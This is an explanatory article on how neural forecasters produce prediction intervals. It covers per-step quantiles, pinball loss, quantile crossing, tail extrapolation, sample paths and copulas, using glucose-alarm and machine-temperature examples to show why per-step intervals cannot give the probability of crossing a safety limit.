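# Prediction intervals from neural forecasters: per-step quantiles, sampled paths and calibration for safety decisions

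## What is a prediction interval, and what does a safety decision need from it?

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. An example is "Tomorrow's high will be between 14 and 19 degrees, with 90% probability." Neural networks that read a sequence of past values now produce such ranges for glucose levels, machine temperatures, weather and the movements of other road users, usually one for each of many future time steps. Alarms and automatic controllers act on these ranges, so it matters what the stated probability refers to.

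A person with type 1 diabetes may wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that reports a reading every five minutes. Software forecasts the next hour's twelve readings. Clinical consensus counts anything below 70 mg/dL as low, and a severe low can cause confusion, seizure, coma or death. The wearer can eat something sugary, an insulin pump can pause, or a parent can get a phone call, but all of these take time to help, so someone has to act on the forecast before the reading falls below the limit. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) tested glucose forecasters on records from four clinical trials, with an alarm that goes off if any predicted value in the next hour falls below a cutoff. A furnace operator with a temperature limit has the same kind of problem.

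### From a distribution to an interval

The readings up to now form the *history* (many papers say *context*). The number of future steps that a forecast covers is its *forecast horizon*, here twelve. Y₆ is the reading six steps, or half an hour, ahead. A probabilistic forecaster predicts a distribution for Y₆ given the history. The *cumulative distribution function* F(y) is the probability that Y₆ is at most y. The *quantile* Q(τ) is the smallest value y at which F(y) reaches the probability τ. Under this distribution, Y₆ has a one in ten chance of being above Q(0.9).

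The range from Q(0.05) to Q(0.95) is a 90% prediction interval. The reading lands at or below Q(0.95) with probability 0.95 and at or below Q(0.05) with probability 0.05, so it lands between them with probability 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives the general rule that the range from Q(α/2) to Q(1 − α/2) contains the outcome with probability 1 − α, provided that F is continuous and is the true distribution. The last condition is hard to meet because a network's quantiles are estimates and can be wrong.

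For a safety limit, the side on which the misses fall also matters. Suppose the 90% interval for Y₆ runs from 70 to 125 mg/dL, with half the misses on each side. The chance of a reading below 70 at that step is then 5% rather than 10%, because the other misses are above 125 and don't affect a low-glucose alarm.

Prediction intervals are easy to confuse with *confidence intervals*, and some older texts use one name for the other. *Forecast Combination* (2016) distinguishes them by whether the quantity can be observed. A prediction interval is for a value that someone will eventually measure, while a confidence interval is for a parameter that nobody can observe directly, such as the wearer's true average glucose at 3 a.m. With enough nights of data, the confidence interval for that average shrinks towards zero width. The prediction interval for tonight's 3 a.m. reading does not, because readings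 vary randomly from night to night, in addition to any uncertainty about the model and its parameters.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

*Nominal coverage* is the share of outcomes that should fall inside their intervals, and *empirical coverage* is the share that does. The two often differ. *Forecast Combination* cites a study in which intervals with 95% nominal coverage contained the outcome only 71% to 87% of the time.

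*Calibration* is broader than coverage and means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies at every quantile, not just for one interval. Over many forecasts, for example, 5% of readings should fall below the stated 0.05 quantile and half below the stated median. A 90% interval can have exactly 90% coverage even if all its misses are on the low side. In that case, 10% of the wearer's readings fall below the lower end, twice the stated 5%.

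A calibrated forecast can still be useless for safety decisions. For example, a forecast could give the same range every five minutes, set to exclude the lowest and highest 5% of the wearer's readings from the past year. If next year resembles this one, about 90% of readings will fall inside the range, but the range never changes, so it can't be used to warn the wearer. This forecast lacks *sharpness*, the narrowness of the forecast distributions. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats calibration and sharpness as complementary, because a forecast has to be both reliable and informative enough to use.

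Glucose forecasts become less accurate further ahead, so calibrated intervals for the twelve readings should widen over the hour. *Intelligent Real-Time Healthcare and Biomedical Monitoring Systems* reports a meta-analysis of ten glucose-forecasting studies in which the typical error (root mean squared error) rose from 15.0 mg/dL at 15 minutes to 35.9 mg/dL at an hour. If all twelve intervals had the same width, they would be too wide at the start of the hour or too narrow by the end.

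### One step or the whole hour

Existing glucose forecasters produce such a fan. Rodriguez-Almeida, Betancort and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability in Personalized Glucose Prediction*, trained a network that outputs quantiles for each future step. They argue that a single predicted value leaves the patient or clinician unaware of how uncertain it is. Each step has its own *per-step distribution*, which statisticians call a marginal distribution. It describes one step, such as Y₆ or Y₇, without regard to the others.

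Plotted together, the per-step intervals form the familiar shaded ribbon around a forecast line. The ribbon doesn't show how one step relates to the next, although it is easy to imagine whole curves running through it. For example, if a glucose reading at 30 minutes is near the bottom of its interval, the reading at 35 minutes will almost certainly be near the bottom too, but the twelve separate distributions don't contain that information.

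The *joint distribution* assigns probabilities to complete hours, all twelve readings at once, so it includes how the readings move together. A twelve-dimensional distribution is awkward to write down or draw, so in practice people work with *sample paths*. Each path is one complete simulated hour, twelve numbers in order, drawn from the joint distribution, and a few hundred or a thousand paths approximate it. The per-step distributions can be recovered from the paths, for example by sorting the sixth numbers from all the paths and reading off quantiles for Y₆. The joint distribution can't be recovered from the per-step distributions alone, because they don't include how the readings depend on each other.

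### Three questions about the same hour

*When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead*, a forecaster's essay, recommends establishing whether the problem concerns one time period or several before any modelling starts. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) extend this idea by sorting operational uses of forecasts into six tasks. Three of them cover most of what a safety decision needs.

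Per-step distributions are enough when a decision depends on the reading at one given step. For example, a nurse who will check on a patient in exactly half an hour may want to know the likely range at that moment. Perez-Diaz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer who compares a furnace's temperature each minute with the interval for that minute, so each comparison involves only one step.

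*Will the whole hour stay inside a band?* Now the promise covers all twelve readings together. The band has a lower and an upper end at each step, and the requirement is

P(L₁ ≤ Y₁ ≤ U₁ and … and L₁₂ ≤ Y₁₂ ≤ U₁₂) ≥ 0.9.

The probability on the left is *simultaneous coverage*. Twelve 90% intervals do not guarantee 90% simultaneous coverage, because an hour counts as covered only if all twelve readings fall inside their intervals. Perez-Diaz and colleagues mention dam managers who plan a week of releases and need the river's discharge to stay within the band on all seven days.

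A glucose alarm needs the probability that the reading crosses the limit at any of the twelve steps. Such a crossing is a *path event*, meaning an event that depends on several steps at once. When the reading crosses may matter as much as whether it does, so Perez-Diaz and colleagues define the first step at which the value crosses and ask for the probability, for every k, that this step comes after step k. Sugar, a paused pump and a phone call to a parent take different amounts of time to help the wearer, and some are too slow if a crossing is expected in ten minutes.

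Per-step distributions are enough to answer the single-step question. The other two require a joint distribution or an assumption about dependence in its place. For the band, a correction based on the errors of whole past forecasts can be used instead. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that per-step distributions do not determine the probability of a crossing, however accurate they are.

Under the clinical definition Namazi and Shakeri use, a low-glucose episode requires three consecutive readings below 70 mg/dL, a standard guard against stray sensor values. The probability of an episode therefore depends on the joint distribution of neighbouring steps, which no single step's distribution gives directly.

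Alarms in use already address whether glucose will cross a limit, mostly without stating a probability. According to *Empowering digital health management with on-device large language models for glucose prediction*, the "Urgent Low Soon" alert on the Dexcom G6 monitor can go off when the device predicts 55 mg/dL or less within 20 minutes. Namazi and Shakeri handle uncertainty by adjusting the alarm's cutoff. They leave the medical limit at 70 mg/dL, tune the cutoff on a separate group of patients until false alarms come close to a chosen number, such as two per patient per day, and then fix it. This is a sensible way to limit false alarms, but it uses the same margin in every situation, even though the spread of possible glucose values may be quite different on a quiet night than in the half hour after a large insulin dose.

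### Why the forecast line looks too smooth

Many forecasters still output one number per step. A line through twelve such numbers looks smoother than a real glucose trace because, as Perez-Diaz and colleagues explain, each number summarises the distribution at its own step. A network trained to minimise squared error outputs the mean of that distribution, and one trained to minimise absolute error outputs the median. The line joins these means or medians, so no actual future has to look like it.

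A forecast of the mean or median can miss a low reading that is certain to happen. Suppose the reading will stay at 90 mg/dL for the whole hour except for a dip to 60 at one of the twelve steps, each equally likely. The mean at every step is 90 minus a twelfth of 30, or 87.5. The median is 90, because eleven of the twelve possible futures have no dip at that step. Both forecasts stay well above the limit for the whole hour.

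*Dirichlet-Guided Group Forecasting for Alleviating Over-smoothing in Time Series Forecasting* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case in which the same history can lead to a rise or a fall. The average of the two is flat and matches neither. The paper proves that the forecast with the smallest expected squared error can be a path the system would never produce, even when every possible future is ordinary.

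The effect also shows up across many forecasts, and there it has an exact size. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, start from a standard identity for the variance of the value h steps ahead, with X for the history:

Var(Y_h) = Var(E[Y_h | X]) + E[Var(Y_h | X)].

The term Var(E[Y_h | X]) is the variance of the best squared-error forecast across histories. The term E[Var(Y_h | X)] is the average variance that remains once the history is known. A perfect mean forecast has only the first kind of variance, so its values spread less than real outcomes unless the future is fully predictable. Green and colleagues call the second term's share of the total variance the *conditional uncertainty gap*. In a simulated noisy system, the Mackey–Glass equation, they found a gap of 0.05 at 20 steps ahead, 0.57 at 100 and 0.87 at 200. At 200 steps, even an ideal mean forecast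 would have only 13% of the variance of the real values.

They also prove that whenever the gap is above zero, no forecaster that gives a single value can both minimise squared error and match the spread of real outcomes. A larger network or longer training will not remove the smoothness, because it comes from predicting the mean. So whether the forecast line crosses 70 is poor evidence of whether the wearer's glucose will.

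### Two designs from 2017

Most neural forecasters that output distributions descend from two designs that Amazon researchers introduced in 2017. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) describes an autoregressive network, which predicts the distribution of the next value, draws a value from it, and uses that value as input for the following step. Running the network to the end of the horizon produces one sample path, and repeated runs represent the joint distribution. *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (Wen, Torkkola and colleagues, 2017) introduced MQ-RNN, which outputs several quantiles for all future steps directly, to avoid the errors that accumulate when a network uses its own predictions as input. It is trained with a loss designed for quantiles. Direct designs typically do not model the dependence between steps, as *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (Kan,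 Park and colleagues, 2022) notes. The software library *GluonTS* (Alexandrov, Benidis and colleagues, 2019) supports both kinds of forecast, storing either a collection of paths, for example a thousand, or a set of quantiles for each step. Time-series foundation models, which train on many series and then forecast new ones without retraining, also use both designs. Perez-Diaz and colleagues give the example of Amazon's Chronos family, where the original model samples paths and its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, output quantiles. The developers report that the newer models are more accurate and much faster, but a user who switches to them needs another way to estimate the probability of a low in the next hour, because quantiles for each step don't determine it.

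## How does a neural network predict a distribution for each future step?

The last layer of a forecasting network, its *output head*, produces a fixed set of numbers for each future step. A single number can only be a best guess. To get a distribution, the developer has to decide what a larger set of numbers will represent and pick a matching training loss, the function that training tries to minimize. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* groups current models by this choice. Some output the parameters of a density, some output probabilities for bins of values, some output quantiles, and some are generators that output only samples. All four can give an interval for Y₆, the glucose reading half an hour ahead, but they differ in how the user gets it and how far to trust its endpoints.

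### Parameters of a density

Here the developer picks a family of distributions in advance, such as the normal, and the network outputs the parameters θ for each step h. For a normal distribution these are the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. The cumulative distribution function is the area under the density p up to the value y:

F_h(y) = ∫ p(z; θ_h) dz, from −∞ to y.

Training minimises the *negative log-likelihood*, −log p(y; θ_h), where y is the value that occurred. The loss is low when the network put a high density on that value. For a normal distribution it equals, apart from a constant,

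log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

A small σ lowers the first term but raises the second when the outcome is far from μ. For a fixed μ, the σ² that minimises the average loss is the average squared error. The network can therefore learn how wide its distribution should be from one observed outcome per prediction, and the training data doesn't need to include the correct widths.

To get an interval, the user inverts the predicted cumulative distribution function F. For a normal distribution with μ = 100 mg/dL and σ = 15 mg/dL, the 90% interval is 100 ± 1.645 × 15, or about 75 to 125 mg/dL. The chance of a reading below 70 mg/dL, two standard deviations under the mean, is about 2.3%.

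The accuracy of these figures depends on the choice of family. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that intervals lose calibration when the developer assumes a normal distribution but the data are skewed or heavy-tailed. They also doubt that any single family suits a foundation model, which has to forecast arbitrary series. Developers have responded with more flexible families. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes how Lag-Llama outputs the parameters of a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Moirai 1 and Toto 1.0 use mixtures, which are weighted sums of simpler distributions.

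When such a model is autoregressive, feeding sampled values back in as input, the formula gives only the next step's distribution. The distributions of later steps are estimated from the samples and need not belong to the chosen family.

### Probabilities over bins

A network can also output a probability for each of a set of bins with boundaries b₀ < b₁ < … < b_K, which requires no choice of distribution family. The distribution can take any shape, including one with two humps. The loss is the *cross-entropy*, −log of the probability the network gave to the bin containing the outcome. Adding up the probabilities from the lowest bin gives the cumulative distribution function at the bin boundaries.

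Suppose the bins for Y₆ are 10 mg/dL wide and run from 60 to 130, with probabilities 0.04, 0.10, 0.24, 0.30, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.03, and that probability spreads evenly within each bin. The running total is 0.04 at 70 and 0.14 at 80, so the 0.05 quantile is a tenth of the way through the 70–80 bin, at 71. The total is 0.88 at 110 and 0.97 at 120, so the 0.95 quantile is about 118. The 90% interval is therefore about 71 to 118 mg/dL.

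TabPFN-TS makes that assumption. The original Chronos model instead turns each value into one of a fixed set of tokens, much as a language model does with pieces of words, and predicts the probability of each token, so the predicted cumulative distribution function rises in steps. Chronos is also autoregressive, so an interval for a later step again comes from samples.

Bins limit the detail of a forecast. The forecast above gives a 4% chance of a reading between 60 and 70, but it doesn't show whether a low reading would be nearer 69 or 61, and it gives no probability to a reading of 55.

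### A generator that outputs only samples

Sundial and TimeDiT have no explicit distribution for any step. They turn random noise into complete future paths, using *flow matching* and *diffusion* respectively, two training methods that a later section explains. A user who wants the distribution at step h has to count:

F_h(y) ≈ (number of paths whose value at step h is at most y) / (number of paths).

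With 200 paths, the user sorts the values for Y₆ and takes roughly the tenth smallest and the tenth largest as the ends of a 90% interval. Estimates further into the tails are noisier. If the true chance of a reading below 70 is 1%, only about two of the 200 paths will contain one.

### Quantile values and the pinball loss

The remaining type outputs the quantiles themselves, Q_h(τ₁), …, Q_h(τ_M), at levels τ that the developer fixes before training. Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0, TiRex, TimesFM and Toto 2.0 all do this. Nobody ever observes a true quantile, only an outcome, so the loss has to be one that an accurate quantile minimises. The *pinball loss* has this property. For an outcome y and a predicted quantile q at level τ, it is

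ρ_τ(y − q) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

At τ = 0.9, the loss is 9 when the prediction is 10 mg/dL too low and 1 when it is 10 mg/dL too high. This asymmetry pushes the prediction up until outcomes above it are rare.

To see where the push stops, consider raising q by a tiny amount ε. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome is above q, and the loss falls by τε. With probability F(q) the outcome is below q, and the loss rises by (1 − τ)ε. The expected change per unit of ε is

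(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

Raising q lowers the expected loss while F(q) is less than τ and increases it once F(q) is greater than τ. The loss is therefore lowest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. If F jumps past τ without equalling it, the minimum is at the jump, and the smallest-value definition of a quantile gives the same point.

To check this with a small example, suppose the readings on ten similar evenings were 84, 89, 91, 95, 97, 101, 104, 110, 118 and 140, and we look for the 0.9 quantile by trying values of q and adding up the ten losses for each.

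| q | Loss from readings below q | Loss from readings above q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10.9 | 34.2 | 45.1 |
| 118 | 17.3 | 19.8 | 37.1 |
| 130 | 28.1 | 9.0 | 37.1 |
| 140 | 37.1 | 0 | 37.1 |
| 150 | 47.1 | 0 | 47.1 |

The loss reaches its minimum at 118, the smallest value with nine of the ten readings at or below it, and stays there up to 140, because nine of the ten readings lie below any value in that gap. Ten readings don't determine the 0.9 quantile any more closely than that. If the highest reading had been 300 instead of 140, 118 would still minimise the loss, because the 0.9 quantile marks where the top tenth of outcomes begins but doesn't show how far above that point they go.

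A network is trained on one outcome for each of a huge number of histories, so it has to generalise across similar ones. This works because, as *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) states, the forecaster that minimises the expected pinball loss outputs the correct quantile for each history, not just one that is right on average. That result holds for the exact minimum over the whole population, whereas actual training uses finite data and stops somewhere near that minimum.

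*Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivative of the pinball loss with respect to q, which is −τ when the outcome is above q and 1 − τ when it is below, whatever the size of the miss. Under squared error, the gradient grows in proportion to the miss, so a few extreme values can dominate. The pinball loss prevents this, but its gradient depends only on the direction of the error, not its size. Partly for this reason, the Toto team switched to a different optimiser (the algorithm that updates the network's weights).

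In practice, developers add up the losses for several levels. Averaging the loss over every level between 0 and 1 and doubling the result would give the CRPS (continuous ranked probability score), a standard measure of a whole per-step distribution. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) approximates the CRPS with only five levels (0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9). The loss at 0.1 represents the whole lower tail, and the model isn't trained on any level below 0.1.

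### Quantile crossing

If a network estimates each quantile without any constraint on their order, the estimates can cross. For example, it might output 123 for the 0.8 quantile of Y₆ and 120 for the 0.9 quantile. The chance of a reading of at most 120 would then be 90%, and the chance of a reading of at most 123 would be 80%, which would require a negative probability between 120 and 123. This is called *quantile crossing*. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) reports that over 80% of observations have at least one crossed pair of neighbouring quantiles in difficult cases, where each level is fitted independently and the spread of the data varies.

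Quantiles can also cross after training. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) took weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from 15 forecasting teams for 50 states and applied a method that corrects each quantile level separately as outcomes come in. After this correction, on average, 87% of time steps had at least one pair of crossed quantiles.

The usual fix for crossed quantiles is to sort the predicted values, and Toto 2.0 does so every time it makes a forecast. Sorting never raises the total pinball loss, as long as every level has equal weight. The loss can be written as max(q − y, 0) + τ(y − q). Reassigning the same values to different levels leaves the sum of the max terms unchanged, and the sum of the −τq terms is lowest when the largest value goes with the largest level. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* objects that sorted values no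 longer minimise the original loss, but this objection is weaker than it sounds because sorting doesn't increase that loss. The paper's other objection is that the underlying model still produced impossible probabilities. This one holds, because crossing is a symptom of poor estimates and sorting hides it.

Other designs make crossing impossible. The t0 model outputs its 0.1 quantile directly and gets each higher one by adding an increment, which the *softplus* function keeps positive. Park, Maddix and colleagues had proposed stacking increments this way in *Learning Quantile Functions without Quantile Crossing for Distribution-free Time Series Forecasting* (2021), and called the result an *incremental quantile function*. A network can also take the level τ as an input, which removes the need for a fixed set of levels. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep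 Lattice Networks* (2025) describes a network of this kind whose output can never decrease as τ rises, trained on levels drawn at random between 0 and 1.

### What a grid of deciles leaves out

Most quantile forecasters predict a fixed set of quantiles. The most common choice is the nine deciles from 0.1 to 0.9, which Moirai 2.0, TiRex and Toto 2.0 all use. The outermost pair gives an 80% interval. A 90% interval needs the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, and a 95% interval needs 0.025 and 0.975, none of which a decile model predicts. In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) examined 80% intervals from Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 on bicycle rentals. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) notes that adding a quantile level to a standard quantile model generally requires retraining it, which few users of a large pretrained model can do.

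Suppose the nine deciles for Y₆ are 82, 88, 92, 96, 99, 102, 106, 112 and 120 mg/dL. The lowest decile shows that the probability of a low reading is at most 10%. The deciles can't show whether it is 0.1% or 9%, a difference that matters a lot when deciding whether to wake someone.

Between two deciles, a simple method works well. Park and colleagues draw a straight line between neighbouring quantiles. For a level α between α_k and α_{k+1},

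Q(α) = w·Q(α_k) + (1 − w)·Q(α_{k+1}), with w = (α_{k+1} − α) / (α_{k+1} − α_k).

The 0.15 quantile in the example is halfway between 82 and 88, at 85. This estimate can't be far off because it lies between two trained quantiles. Meyer and colleagues checked this for t0 on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. Across the six levels they interpolated, the share of outcomes below the quantile differed from the intended level by at most 0.011, compared with at most 0.013 for the five trained levels.

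### Beyond the last quantile

Quantile levels below 0.1 or above 0.9 have a trained value on only one side. The software for t0 and TiRex *clamps* these levels: a request for any level below 0.1 returns the 0.1 quantile, and any level above 0.9 returns the 0.9 quantile. A user who asks t0 for a 98% interval therefore gets the 80% interval. On GIFT-Eval, 10.9% of outcomes fell below the value t0 returned as its 0.01 quantile.

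Park and colleagues extend the curve with exponential tails instead. In the lower tail, for levels up to α₁,

Q(α) = Q(α₂) + (1/β)·log(α/α₂),

where β is the value that makes the curve pass through both of the lowest trained quantiles. With deciles, α₁ is 0.1 and α₂ is 0.2. The arithmetic turns out to be easy: each halving of the probability lowers the quantile by the same amount, which is the gap between the 0.2 and 0.1 quantiles. In the example that gap is 88 − 82 = 6 mg/dL. The 0.05 quantile is then 76 and the 0.025 quantile is 70. In the upper tail the gap is 8, which gives 128 for the 0.95 quantile and 136 for the 0.975 quantile. The nine deciles now yield a 90% interval of 76 to 128, a 95% interval of 70 to 136, and a 2.5% chance of a reading of 70 or less.

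Meyer and colleagues added these tails to t0 without retraining it. Over the 97 tasks, the share of outcomes below the 0.01 quantile fell from 10.9% to 1.6%, and the pinball loss at that level fell by about 40%. They also compared several models on 12 of the tasks:

| Model | Source of the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles | Outcomes below the 0.01 quantile | Outcomes above the 0.99 quantile | Outcomes inside the 80% interval |
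|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, as released | clamping | 9.1% | 11.1% | 79.8% |
| t0-alpha, exponential tails | extrapolation | 0.8% | 2.4% | 79.8% |
| TiRex | clamping | 9.9% | 10.7% | 79.4% |
| Toto 1.0 | 256 samples | 1.3% | 2.4% | 78.3% |
| Chronos-2 | trained directly | 0.9% | 1.6% | 74.4% |

Extrapolation did about as well here as sampling or training on the extreme levels. Even so, more than 2% of outcomes fell above the 0.99 quantile for t0 and Toto, when only 1% should.

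These are averages over many series, but a safety decision usually concerns one patient or one machine in an unusual state. Suppose two evenings have the same nine deciles as above. On a quiet evening, the lowest tenth of possible readings all lie between 75 and 82. On the other, the wearer has just taken a large dose of insulin, and the lowest tenth are all below 60. The pinball loss at the nine decile levels has the same minimisers on both evenings, because they depend only on where each tenth of the outcomes begins. The exponential rule therefore gives a 2.5% chance of a reading at or below 70 on both, when the true chance is zero on the quiet evening and 10% on the other. The rule assumes a shape for the tail, which is where the dangerous readings are. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe going from deciles to the 1st or 99th percentile without retraining as unreliable.

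A better assumption about the tails can help. Park and colleagues also let the network learn how fast each tail decays, or use a generalized Pareto distribution, which can represent heavier tails than the exponential. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) applies exponential tails to deciles but makes the lower tail decay towards zero, since none of its series can be negative. Cho and Matteson summarize the model's spread by fitting the scale of a normal distribution to all the reported quantiles together, then estimate the shape of the errors from past forecasts. Each of these methods still needs information about the tails that the deciles don't contain.

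The alternative is to train on extreme levels from the start. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) use 21 levels (0.01, then 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, then 0.99) to capture rare events and support risk-aware forecasting. The model gives 90% and 98% intervals directly, and a 95% interval by interpolating between trained quantiles. A later manuscript (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) compared Chronos-2 with other models that support extreme quantiles at the 90%, 95% and 98% levels, and Chronos-2 had the best result in 23 of 24 comparisons. That test left out the 80% interval, where Meyer and colleagues found that Chronos-2 captured only 74.4% of outcomes, so a model can do well at extreme levels and still have central intervals that are too narrow.

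Even when a model is trained on the 0.01 quantile, it has little data to learn from in that tail, because only about one training outcome in a hundred falls below the quantile. For a general-purpose model, few of those outcomes will be glucose readings after a large insulin dose.

### Why developers moved from samples to quantiles

Perez-Diaz and colleagues found in 2025 that two-thirds of published time-series foundation models produced only point or parametric forecasts. Quantile outputs have become standard among the leading models, though, and several model families switched to them from earlier designs that used sampling.

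One reason to predict quantiles directly is speed. To draw 1,000 paths of twelve readings one step at a time, a model must make 12,000 predictions, while a direct quantile model produces all twelve distributions in a single pass. Amazon's developers report on Hugging Face's *Chronos-Bolt (Tiny)* page that the Bolt models run up to 250 times faster than original Chronos models of the same size and use a twentieth of the memory. Chronos-2 can cover up to 1,024 future steps in one pass.

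The newer models are also more accurate. According to the same page, the base version of Chronos-Bolt outperforms the much slower large version of the original Chronos across 27 datasets. Direct prediction keeps errors from building up as they do in autoregressive sampling. It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the quantiles, since Chronos-Bolt also reads its history in patches of several values rather than one at a time.

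Training stability mattered too. Moirai 1 output a mixture distribution and typically drew 100 samples per step. *Moirai 2.0* (2025) replaced this with quantiles, and one reason it gives is that the log-likelihood can suffer from collapsing variance and unstable gradients when there are outliers. In the normal formula above, the network can push σ towards zero on a nearly constant series, and the loss then falls without limit. Khwaja and colleagues had a related problem with larger versions of Toto, whose Student-t mixture became numerically unstable and diverged when predictions came close to zero.

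In exchange, the developers gave up the joint distribution and the freedom to estimate any quantile level by counting samples, although 100 samples give only a rough 0.01 quantile. Meyer and colleagues, whose own model outputs quantiles, acknowledge that sample paths still have an advantage when the structure across steps matters.

Quantile models can still produce curves that look like sampled paths. When a forecast is too long for one pass, t0 copies the history five times and extends each copy with a different quantile, using the 0.1 quantile at every step for one copy and the 0.9 quantile for another. This carries some uncertainty into the next stretch of the forecast, but the five curves are not samples. A real glucose trace almost never stays at its 0.1 quantile for a whole hour, and the share of these curves that dip below 70 does not estimate the probability of a low.

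## Why can per-step intervals not give the chance of crossing a limit?

Suppose a machine must stay below 100 °C, and a forecaster predicts its temperature at twelve five-minute steps. At every step the predicted distribution is normal with mean 80 °C and standard deviation 10 °C, so each 90% interval runs from 63.6 to 96.4 °C. The limit is two standard deviations above the mean, which leaves a 2.3% chance of exceeding it at any one step. Even if all twelve distributions are exactly right, the chance that the temperature exceeds 100 °C in at least one step during the hour can be anything from 2.3% to 27.3%.

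The lowest figure applies if the steps move in lockstep, so that a temperature in the top 2.3% of its distribution at the first step is in the top 2.3% at every step. The chance of a crossing during the hour is then the same as at a single step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − 0.97725¹² = 24.1%. The highest figure applies if at most one step can exceed the limit in any hour. The chance of a crossing is then the sum of the twelve probabilities, 12 × 2.275% = 27.3%. It cannot be higher, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances (*Boole's inequality*).

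A real machine is probably somewhere in between. In a crude model, the temperature holds each level for three steps and then jumps to an unrelated one. The hour then contains four independent draws, so the chance of a crossing is 1 − 0.97725⁴ = 8.8%.

| How the steps relate | Hours with at least one crossing | Average number of steps above the limit in those hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | 2.3% | 12 |
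| Blocks of three | 8.8% | 3.10 |
| Independent | 24.1% | 1.13 |
| Never two at once | 27.3% | 1 |

In every row the two numbers multiply to 0.273, the average number of steps above the limit per hour. The per-step distributions determine this average, but not whether those steps are spread thinly over many hours or bunched into a few. An operator who shuts the machine down when the risk exceeds 10% would do so in the last two cases but not in the first two, even though the twelve intervals are the same in every case.

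### Sklar's theorem and the proof

The mathematician Abe Sklar showed in 1959 how to separate the part of a joint distribution that the intervals contain from the part they lack. First replace each reading by its level, U_k = F_k(Y_k), where F_k is the cumulative distribution function for step k. A reading that lands on its 0.3 quantile has level 0.3. If F_k is continuous and correct, the level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the step's mean or spread. All that remains is how the twelve levels go together, and their joint cumulative distribution function is the *copula*, C. Sklar's theorem states that every joint distribution has the form

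P(Y₁ ≤ y₁, …, Y₁₂ ≤ y₁₂) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F₁₂(y₁₂)).

When the per-step distributions are continuous, each joint distribution has only one copula. But any copula can be combined with any set of per-step distributions to give a valid joint distribution, so a model that outputs only F₁ to F₁₂ does not specify the copula C.

The proof by Perez-Diaz and colleagues that per-step distributions cannot determine the probability of a path event compares the two most extreme copulas for two time steps:

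- In lockstep, both steps have the same level, and C(u₁, u₂) = min(u₁, u₂).
- In opposition, the second level is one minus the first, and C(u₁, u₂) = max(u₁ + u₂ − 1, 0).

Let a and b be the probabilities that the temperature is at or below the limit at the first and second step. The probability of no crossing is C(a, b), which is min(a, b) in lockstep and max(a + b − 1, 0) in opposition. These two values differ whenever a and b are both strictly between 0 and 1. In the example both are 0.977, so the chance of a crossing in the first two steps is 2.3% in lockstep and 4.55% in opposition. The per-step distributions are the same in both cases, so they can't determine that chance. Perez-Diaz and colleagues extend the argument to longer horizons and to other quantities that depend on several steps, such as sums and maxima.

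The upper figure of 27.3% for twelve steps is still reachable, even though three or more steps cannot all be opposites of one another. One way to reach it is to draw a random level between 0 and 1 for the first step and add a twelfth for each later step, starting again from 0 after reaching 1. Each step taken alone still has a uniformly distributed level, but the twelve levels are always a twelfth apart, so at most one can be in the top 2.3%. No machine heats and cools like that, but the twelve intervals do not rule it out.

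A better forecaster trained with a per-step loss would not help, because that loss has the same value for every copula. More data and a larger network improve the per-step distributions F₁ to F₁₂ but teach the model nothing about the copula C. The usual benchmarks ignore C too. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PathFM*, measured how much this matters, using a model that generates whole paths. They kept all 128 sampled values at every step and changed only which values belonged to the same path, so the per-step distributions stayed identical. They then scored the paths on 94 tasks with six measures that depend on the whole path, including the total, the maximum and the time of the first crossing of a threshold. With the model's own pairing, the average loss was 55% below that of a baseline that repeats the last season's values. With random pairing it was 47% below, so shuffling raised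 the loss by about a fifth.

### Bands that hold for the whole hour

The machine's twelve 90% intervals have the same problem when someone reads them as one band. The temperature stays inside all twelve with probability 0.9¹² = 28% if the steps are independent, and 90% if they all miss in the same hours. The probability can also be zero, because each step misses its interval in 10% of hours, and the misses of twelve steps can be spread so that every hour contains at least one.

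The *Bonferroni correction* guarantees a joint coverage level without any knowledge of the copula. By Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the twelve separate chances. Keeping that sum at 10% limits each step to a miss rate of 0.1/12 = 0.83%, so each step needs a 99.17% interval. A normal 99.17% interval extends 2.64 standard deviations on each side instead of 1.645, so the band becomes 60% wider and runs from 53.6 to 106.4 °C. It now includes the 100 °C limit, which was outside the original intervals. For a day of 288 five-minute steps, the corrected band would be more than twice as wide as the original.

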